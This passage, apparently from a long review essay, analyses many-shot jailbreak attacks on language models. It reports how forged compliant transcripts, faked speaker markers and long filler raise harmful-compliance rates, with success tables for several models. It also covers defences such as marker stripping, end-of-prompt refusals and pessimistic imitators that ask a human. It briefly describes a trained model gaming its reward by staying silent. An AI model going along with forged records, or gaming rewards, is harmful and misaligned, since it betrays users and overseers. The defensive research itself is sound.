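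The distance $d(x)$ between the imitator and the demonstrators does not settle this choice. It depends on $D(A\mid x)$, the demonstrators' probability of giving an answer. A researcher could try to find this probability by searching the demonstrators' writing for every occurrence of $x$ and counting what came next. But the careful librarians never produced this transcript, so there is nothing to count and the probability is undefined. The researcher could instead put $x$ in front of a demonstrator and watch what she does. This works for any $x$, but nobody does it when training a model on existing text.

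The two references can be far apart even when the imitator is perfect, as a small version of Wolf and colleagues' mixture of good and bad writers shows. Suppose one writer in 1,000 is careless and grants 90% of improper requests, while the rest grant 1%. Before seeing any examples, a perfect predictor of these writers expects an improper request to succeed about 1% of the time. A careless writer is 90 times as likely as a careful one to grant a request, so two granted requests in a row raise the odds that the writer is careless from 1 in 1,000 to about 8 to 1. The predictor then expects the next request to succeed about 80% of the time, but a careful person handed the same two examples would still grant it 1% of the time. No model can be close to both references, because its errors against them must add up to at least 0.79.

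Choosing the demonstrators carefully doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a developer trains an imitator only on careful librarians, and after training it assigns a probability of just $10^{-12}$ to the writer being careless. Seven granted requests in the prompt would raise the odds of a careless writer to nearly 50 to 1. To be sure of still acting like a careful librarian after 256 examples, the imitator would need to start with a probability below $10^{-500}$, and no amount of evidence about real librarians could justify a probability that low.

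Real models don't follow this calculation closely. It predicts a sudden collapse within a few examples, but Claude 2.0 needed dozens or hundreds, and its negative log-probability fell gradually.

Still, there is some evidence that a model trained almost purely to imitate text continues the kind of text it is given. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the version of Llama-3.1-8B without chat-assistant training. Harmful examples in the prompt made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, while harmless examples did not.

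Under Cialdini's principle of commitment, people tend to act consistently with what they have already said or done. This gives the careful librarian no reason to comply, because someone else wrote the transcript. A many-shot prompt works like a false memory, and people are seldom given a forged record of their own past behaviour that they can't tell from a real one.

### Marking the record as somebody else's words

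Chat models can tell these two situations apart by special markers in their prompts. The markers show which parts came from the user and which from the assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that training teaches a model to treat the two differently. Text marked as the assistant's usually shows proper behaviour, while text marked as the user's may contain errors, rudeness or harmful requests. If an attacker can insert the assistant's markers, the model treats the false record as its own past replies. A company that hosts a model can remove these markers from anything a user sends. The attacker can then only imitate them with ordinary text, so the false record reaches the model as a document supplied by the user.

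Ackerman and Panickssery compared the two conditions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three sets of harmful requests and one in which the bad behaviour was insulting the user. Each prompt had as many examples as would reliably fit, 28 for one set and 48 for the others. Two language models judged the replies to 100 prompts in each condition. The table gives the percentage they found appropriate, averaged over the two. The last column is for a version of the model that Ackerman and Panickssery trained to resist the attack, tested with the real markers in place.

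| Behaviour | Real markers | Imitation markers | Real markers, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55 | 99 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78.5 | 100 | 96 |
| Insults | 3.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 |

Removing the real markers stopped nearly all the attacks on harmful requests, although the words of the transcript stayed the same. This suggests that much of the attack's effect on this model came from the model mistaking the transcript for its own behaviour. Once the transcript was marked as somebody else's, the model behaved more like the careful person who is handed a transcript.

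Ackerman and Panickssery are more cautious. They suspect that a model this small may have failed to identify who was speaking when the markers were unfamiliar, and they expect a larger model to have less trouble. Anil and colleagues' results support this. On Claude 2.0, changing how the record marked its speakers altered the starting point but not the exponent, and if anything made the attack more effective. They also found that a model's internal representations of unfamiliar speaker labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels over the first few examples. A capable model can apparently learn from the record which speaker it is supposed to be.

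Ackerman and Panickssery trained on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that ended in a proper reply. This raised the rate of appropriate replies to at least 96% on every set. Unlike Anil and colleagues, they found that training flattened the power law, and on some sets adding examples to the prompt no longer helped the attacker. They think their training worked better because half of their many-shot prompts used imitation markers.

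Ackerman and Panickssery also used a different model, trained on longer records, and could test at most 48 examples because the model's context window held only 8,192 tokens. For one set of harmful requests the slope didn't disappear, and they estimate that the trained model would start to comply at about 256 examples. That is about four times as much text as its window can hold, but the models most at risk from this attack have much longer windows.

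The training did little harm to ordinary use. The trained model did as well as before on a task it could learn only from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. Comparing the two models' replies side by side, the judges preferred the trained model's refusals, which tended to address the particular request instead of giving a stock apology. But they preferred the original model's replies in ordinary conversation, with one judge favouring them 53% to 22%.

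Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to mark authorship directly, by adding a signal for "the user wrote this" or "you wrote this" to the model's internal state. The signal was either too weak to have an effect or so strong that it also disrupted normal processing. Nobody has yet made a model reliably keep track of its own words this way.

### Whether the content of the examples matters

If a many-shot prompt works by teaching a pattern, harmless examples should not help an attacker. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They compared harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, a single repeated example, essays, and meaningless placeholder text. They measured success on 50 harmful requests that models had refused when asked alone, and repeated each test five times with the examples in a different order.

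On Meta's Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even the meaningless text often did. The number of examples mattered less than the length of the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B complied 88% of the time when 128 long examples filled its context window, but only 4% of the time when 128 shorter ones took up about a quarter of it. Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that length is the main cause and that the attack doesn't depend on the model learning harmful patterns.

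However, all these comparisons also contained an adversarial instruction, itself a kind of jailbreak, so the filler may have made the model worse at resisting that instruction without teaching it anything. The effect also varied by model. Alibaba's Qwen models were more resistant to the filler, and on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, repeating harmless examples lowered the success rate from 13% with no examples to 3% with 512.

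Kim, Lee and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, with harmful examples and a neutral instruction. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | 128 examples | 256 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 10 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 | 4 | 78 |

The power law describes a gradual change, but two of these models went from mostly refusing to mostly complying in a single doubling. The jump came when the prompt nearly filled their 128,000-token window, so it may have more to do with models working badly near that limit than with in-context learning. The rates also don't increase steadily with model size. The largest Qwen model was the most resistant, contrary to what Anil and colleagues found within the Claude family.

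Llama-3.1-8B never complied in this test, though it complied with a large share of the harmful requests in Ackerman and Panickssery's. One likely reason is that Kim, Lee and colleagues labelled the speakers in their records with ordinary words. Ackerman and Panickssery also saw almost no successes in a similar condition, which used imitation markers. This explanation is only a guess because the requests and judges differed too, but a direct test would take little effort.

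### Putting a warning or a refusal last

Defenders can also add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 against attacks with 205 examples, which succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Placing twenty examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the success rate only to 54%. Placing a short warning both before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

Anil and colleagues put the same two fixed warnings around every prompt, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse. Some accounts of this result say that a classifier identified and altered the suspicious prompts, but the paper describes no classifier in this experiment. Anil and colleagues didn't measure how the warnings affected ordinary requests, and they recommend that future work do so. The paper is also inconsistent about which requests the figures cover. The main text gives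 them for one category, while the appendix describes 256 questions drawn from all the categories.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, add one fixed example of a harmful request and a clear refusal after the user's request, just before the model answers. They report these success rates, in percent, for many-shot prompts with 32 examples. The perplexity filter needs token probabilities that the two commercial models don't provide.

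| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | Ten examples of refusal | One refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 35.5 | 34.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | – | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | – | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The perplexity filter did little, as with other readable jailbreaks. The single refusal hardly affected normal use. Llama's average score on seven tests of ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and on a test of overcaution it refused 9.2% of harmless requests, up from 9.0%.

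Chen and colleagues explain many-shot prompts as a temporary kind of training, in which reading $N$ harmful examples shifts a model's internal state much as $N$ small training steps on those examples would. With one example in the prompt, the model's internal representation of one harmful request lay among those of other harmful requests. It moved steadily as they added examples, and by 16 it lay among those of harmless requests. They argue that one refusal can undo this shift because safety training has made models respond especially strongly to refusals.

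The position of a refusal in the prompt matters a great deal, although under the theory it shouldn't, because the refusal's effect is simply added to that of the harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with the same refusal in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Anil and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the refusals that failed came before the examples, while the warning that worked came both before and after them. The simplest explanation is that models give extra weight to what they have read most recently. If so, the company running the model has an advantage, because it assembles the prompt and can always put its own text last.

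Chen and colleagues' main experiments don't include an attack designed around their defence, so the rates of about 4% may be optimistic. Some of their figures without the defence are also inconsistent. The table gives 39.5% for Qwen with 32 examples, but the text gives 22.0% with 32 examples, rising to 39.5% with more.

### Newer models with long windows

Published tests include commercial models from 2024 and 2025, but not the leading models of 2026. Without a defence, Chen and colleagues' many-shot prompts succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, the rates were 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Anil and colleagues had reached 39% to 73% on Claude 2.0 with 205 examples. The studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers have made progress against this attack.

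Many-shot prompts are also no longer the most effective readable attack on such models. In the same tests, an attack that escalated gradually over a conversation succeeded on 46% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and 57% of those to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Here too the conversation contains earlier compliant answers, but the model actually gave them, so removing false markers wouldn't help.

It is also unclear how far the progress extends to the longest prompts. If examples are as long as those Anil and colleagues used, 256 of them take up fewer than 90,000 tokens, and a million-token window has room for more than ten times as many. If the power law still holds with an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of zero, ten times as many examples would cut the negative log-probability to less than a third of its value at 256. None of these studies tested a prompt that long.

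## Imitators that ask a person when unsure

Filters, paraphrasers and added warnings work on the text that reaches the model. A developer could instead accept any text and have the imitator hand over to a person whenever it is unsure what its demonstrators would do. In 2021 Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed a pessimistic imitator that works this way, so it never has to check whether an input looks natural.

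### How the imitator decides when to ask

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each model assigns a probability to every action she might take in every situation, and has a weight that estimates how likely it is to be the true one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to her action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It doesn't update the weights after its own actions, because those are not evidence about her.

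At each step, the program does three things:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number the developer sets. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the second model stays because 0.3 is more than $0.2\times0.9$, but the third goes because 0.1 is less than $0.2\times1$.
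2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it.
3. It picks an action with those probabilities. They add up to less than 1 unless the models agree, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose three plausible models assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to an action, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to its only alternative. The lowest values are 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8, so the imitator acts by itself with probability 0.8 and asks a person with probability 0.2.

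Now suppose an unfamiliar input arrives, and two equally plausible models give the action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The lowest probability is 0.1 for both the action and the alternative, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability of 0.8. An ordinary imitator that averaged the two models would take each action half the time and never ask. If the first model is right, the demonstrator would choose the alternative only 10% of the time, so the ordinary imitator chooses it five times as often as the demonstrator would. With the pessimistic imitator, the alternative is chosen 18% of the time: 10% by the imitator itself and 8% by the demonstrator when asked.

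This is an instance of a general limit that follows from the rule. Let $\theta$ be the probability of asking on input $x$, and $D(a\mid x)$ the probability that the demonstrator would take action $a$. If the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability for $a$ can't be higher than the true one, so the probability that $a$ happens is

$$\min_m m(a\mid x)+\theta\,D(a\mid x)\;\le\;(1+\theta)\,D(a\mid x)$$

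On any one input, an action is at most twice as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, and an action she would never take doesn't happen. This limit is the same for gibberish, a flattering letter or a transcript of several hundred exchanges, whereas the bound $\varepsilon/P(x)$ for an ordinary imitator weakens as the prompt gets rarer.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method on a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The agent picks each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models of her. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes.

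Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator consulted a person about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so it consulted a person on roughly 4% of recommendations. The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. For one combination of features that the true agent would choose 22% of the time, the plausible models gave probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest.

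### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees require that the true demonstrator is on the list of models, that a person can answer whenever the imitator asks, and that $\alpha$ is well below $w$, the true model's starting weight. The imitator then keeps the true model for the whole run with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. In the restaurant example, $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$, so if all the models started with equal weights, the chance of ever dropping the true one was at most about five in a billion.

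Provided it stays, the imitator's probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The questions also become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Bigr]\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\,(24/w+12)$$

The imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate, because the sum on the left would then be infinite. The inequality also limits the expected number of questions. This limit grows as the two-thirds power of the number of steps, so a run 1,000 times as long has a limit 100 times as high.

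But in the restaurant example, the right-hand side of the limit is about $2\times10^{50}$, while the imitator asked about 487 times. The theorem shows that the imitator asks less and less often, but it gives no useful idea of when. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda found the dependence on $\alpha^{-3}$ disappointing and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

The proofs allow the environment, meaning whatever produces the inputs, to respond in any way to everything that has happened so far. It could therefore be a hostile user who reads each answer before choosing the next message. That user could waste the demonstrator's time with inputs on which the models disagree. Her answers would gradually rule out the wrong models, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this would happen within her working life.

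The results about whole sequences of events also require the environment to be "fair", meaning that it reacts to an answer in the same way whether the person or the program gave it. This could easily fail in practice, because a person usually takes longer to reply than a program. A hostile user could time the answers and save the worst messages for when the program seems to be acting alone. The single-step limit would still hold.

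By the last theorem, if the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause some event over a whole run, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too. This guarantee is very weak for short runs. With one step, two actions, $w=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.01$, it limits the imitator's probability of causing an event only if the demonstrator's probability is below about $10^{-214}$. Multiplying the single-step factors gives a more useful bound. If the imitator asks with probability 0.01 at each of 20 steps, no event is more than $1.01^{20}$, or about 1.22, times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator.

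The hardest requirement to meet is that the true demonstrator be on the list. If every model on the list gives an action a probability of 0.9 and the demonstrator would take it 20% of the time, the imitator takes it 90% of the time and never asks a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. They think a close enough approximation would plausibly be sufficient, but they haven't proved it.

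### Why staying close to an ordinary imitator isn't enough

Most chat models' further training includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original imitator. Cohen and colleagues argue that this penalty doesn't keep the models humanlike, because a careful imitator gives some probability to behaviour its demonstrators would never show.

Their proof takes a program that models the demonstrator and adds a clause that makes it switch, after some event that has never happened before, to whatever earns nearly the most reward. The original and altered programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before the event can distinguish them. The idealised imitator in the proof halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so if the clause takes 20 bits, the altered program keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. A trained model that copies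 the altered program after the event incurs a total KL penalty of at most about $\ln 2^{20}$, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

The teacher that learned to stay silent likewise incurred most of its penalty in the first few replies. Cohen and colleagues also made the conversations longer without raising the total KL limit. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats, and more frequent with a limit of 20. This happened even though the teacher had less KL divergence available per word, which might be expected to keep it closer to the original model. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation, not the average per token.

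Cohen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 compare transcripts. It rated the original model's teaching better than the trained teacher's in 84.7% of pairs at the 10-nat limit and 88.7% at the 20-nat limit. The experiment tested one task and only a few training runs. They discarded one run because the teacher hadn't learned to earn much reward. The experiment also doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the theorem is about behaviour that is simple *because* it earns nearly the maximum reward, and they say they haven't tested that part.

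They propose measuring drift from a pessimistic imitator. As long as the true model is on the list, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as the divergence from the demonstrator, so a developer who limits the first also limits the second.

In the example with two models, suppose that the demonstrator would take the alternative 10% of the time, and further training makes the model take it every time. Measured from the ordinary imitator, which gives the alternative a probability of 0.5, the change is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Measured from the pessimistic imitator, which gives it a probability of 0.1, the change is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, the same as when measured from the demonstrator. A limit of 1 nat would therefore allow the change if measured from the ordinary imitator, but forbid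 it if measured from the pessimistic one.

If the models disagree strongly enough, every course of action may be over the limit, so the trained model has to be allowed to do nothing or ask a person. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a practical amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues call this an open question, and so they have not tested the imitator in experiments.

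### Attempts to build something similar

An obvious approximation is to train an ensemble of imitators and treat them as the list of plausible models, though networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

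Robotics research gives some reason for concern. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble of models to penalise a learner for entering unfamiliar situations. With one type of learner, the disagreement often stayed below the penalty threshold, so the learner received almost the same positive signal everywhere.

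Language adds a difficulty because an answer consists of many small choices. If an ensemble's disagreement leads it to ask with probability 0.02 at each token, it will ask at least once in about 98% of 200-token answers. Many of those questions would be about wording.

The closest practical relative of the pessimistic imitator avoids this by comparing whole answers. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts with $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, though nobody knows which. The program picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and finds the probability each model gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$. Otherwise it tries again, and after $R$ failures it gives no answer.

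For every prompt and every set of harmful answers, the chance of a harmful answer is at most $R$ times the average chance among the $s$ safest models. With $s=1$ and $R=1$, each answer has the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the pessimistic rule without asking a person. The three models in the first example would then produce an answer 80% of the time and nothing the other 20%.

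Even harmless language models word things differently, so they may give very little probability to the same whole answers, and a program that compares whole answers would then hardly ever respond. Kalai and colleagues expect more agreement on short, constrained answers, such as yes or no. They tested consensus sampling on image generation, with two ordinary sources and a third that hid a credit card number in its pictures. It never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer 37% of the time with $R=1$ and always answered with $R=4$. The test used only 30 prompts, so the true rate of bad pictures could still be as high as 12%, and they describe it as a simple check that the method works as predicted. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), aims to keep such a group able to answer eventually as long as fewer than half of its models are hostile.

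Other systems rely on a model's uncertainty. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, take the most common of many responses and decline to answer if its share of the votes is below a chosen threshold. They report that this made the remaining answers much more trustworthy on arithmetic problems and questions about clinical notes. *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026) computes uncertainty from the probabilities of individual tokens. *LightDefense* (2025) uses a model's uncertainty about a prompt to decide how strongly to push its answer towards safety.

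This kind of uncertainty is a poor substitute for disagreement about the demonstrator. If librarians grant a certain kind of request exactly half the time, a perfect model of them is as uncertain as it can be, but asking a person would teach it nothing. A model can also be confident and wrong on an input unlike any it has seen. Guarantees for declining to answer also tend to assume ordinary inputs. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) states that its certified limits on risk hold only under an assumption called exchangeability, roughly that new questions come from the same source as the ones used to set the limits. An attacker's questions violate this assumption, so the limits need not hold for them.

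The most developed theory since 2025, in Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), extends the idea beyond imitation. Their agent pursues rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. It hands control to a human or trusted AI mentor whenever its expected total reward falls to −1 or below, on a scale where steady perfect rewards are worth 1. If $L$ is 999, a 0.2% chance of being stuck with the worst reward is enough to make it hand over control. After steady high rewards, the agent is confident in familiar situations, but it can't rule out the worst reward in a new one.

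Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that, with $L$ large enough, it never causes any given simple kind of event before a mentor does. The protection ends once a mentor has caused the event, so lasting protection depends on mentors who never do. The agent also avoids good surprises along with bad ones. No computer can run the agent as defined, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave workable approximations to future research.

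### Readable prompts

An imitator that asks a person when unsure handles strange but harmless text better than a perplexity filter does. A misspelled letter or a serial number has high perplexity, but if every plausible model agrees on what a librarian would do with it, the imitator answers without asking. It would ask about gibberish found by a computer search only if the models disagreed on what the librarian would do.

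In theory, a forged record of a librarian giving out private information also has less effect on this kind of imitator. It updates its weights only on actions the demonstrator really took, so 256 invented replies in a user's message are no evidence about her. When the imitator does ask her, she treats the document as someone else's writing. An ensemble of ordinary language models lacks this advantage, because if they all tend to continue whatever pattern they are given, they will agree with one another and the system won't ask a person.

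With persuasive requests, the result depends on whether the models disagree about how persuadable the demonstrators are. Suppose the librarians would give way to a certain false letter 10% of the time, and three plausible models predict 2%, 10% and 30%. The imitator gives way by itself 2% of the time, refuses by itself 70% of the time, and asks a librarian the other 28%. Counting the times the librarian gives way when asked, the letter succeeds about 4.8% of the time, less than half the human rate.

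Current models sometimes disagree this much. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 64 points apart in Jordan's door-in-the-face test, so an imitator that used them as two models of the same demonstrator would ask 64% of the time. But Cialdini's principles raised compliance in every model that Meincke and colleagues tested, and Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to protect less against jailbreaks than against flaws planted in a single model, because some jailbreaks work on many models. If a prompt shifted all the models in the same way, they would still agree, and the imitator wouldn't ask.

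Better models don't stop the imitator from giving in to requests that the human demonstrators would sometimes give in to. Once every plausible model correctly predicts that a librarian would grant the false letter 10% of the time, the imitator stops asking a person and grants it 10% of the time too, which is within the human bound.

Asking can also fail when the people are much harder to fool than their imitator. In the example of the executors' letters, a tenth are frauds, which the librarians catch by telephone. If the training data contain only the letters and the final decisions, every plausible model will learn the same 90% approval rate, so the imitator will approve nine in ten of the frauds without asking. It can't tell whether a letter is genuine, but it asks only when it is unsure how often librarians approve such letters.

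The true demonstrator is not on the list here, because no model whose only input is the letter can describe a person who also makes a telephone call. The developer could fix this by recording the call as an action and the solicitor's reply as an input. The models would then learn that the librarians telephone first, and the imitator would telephone first too.
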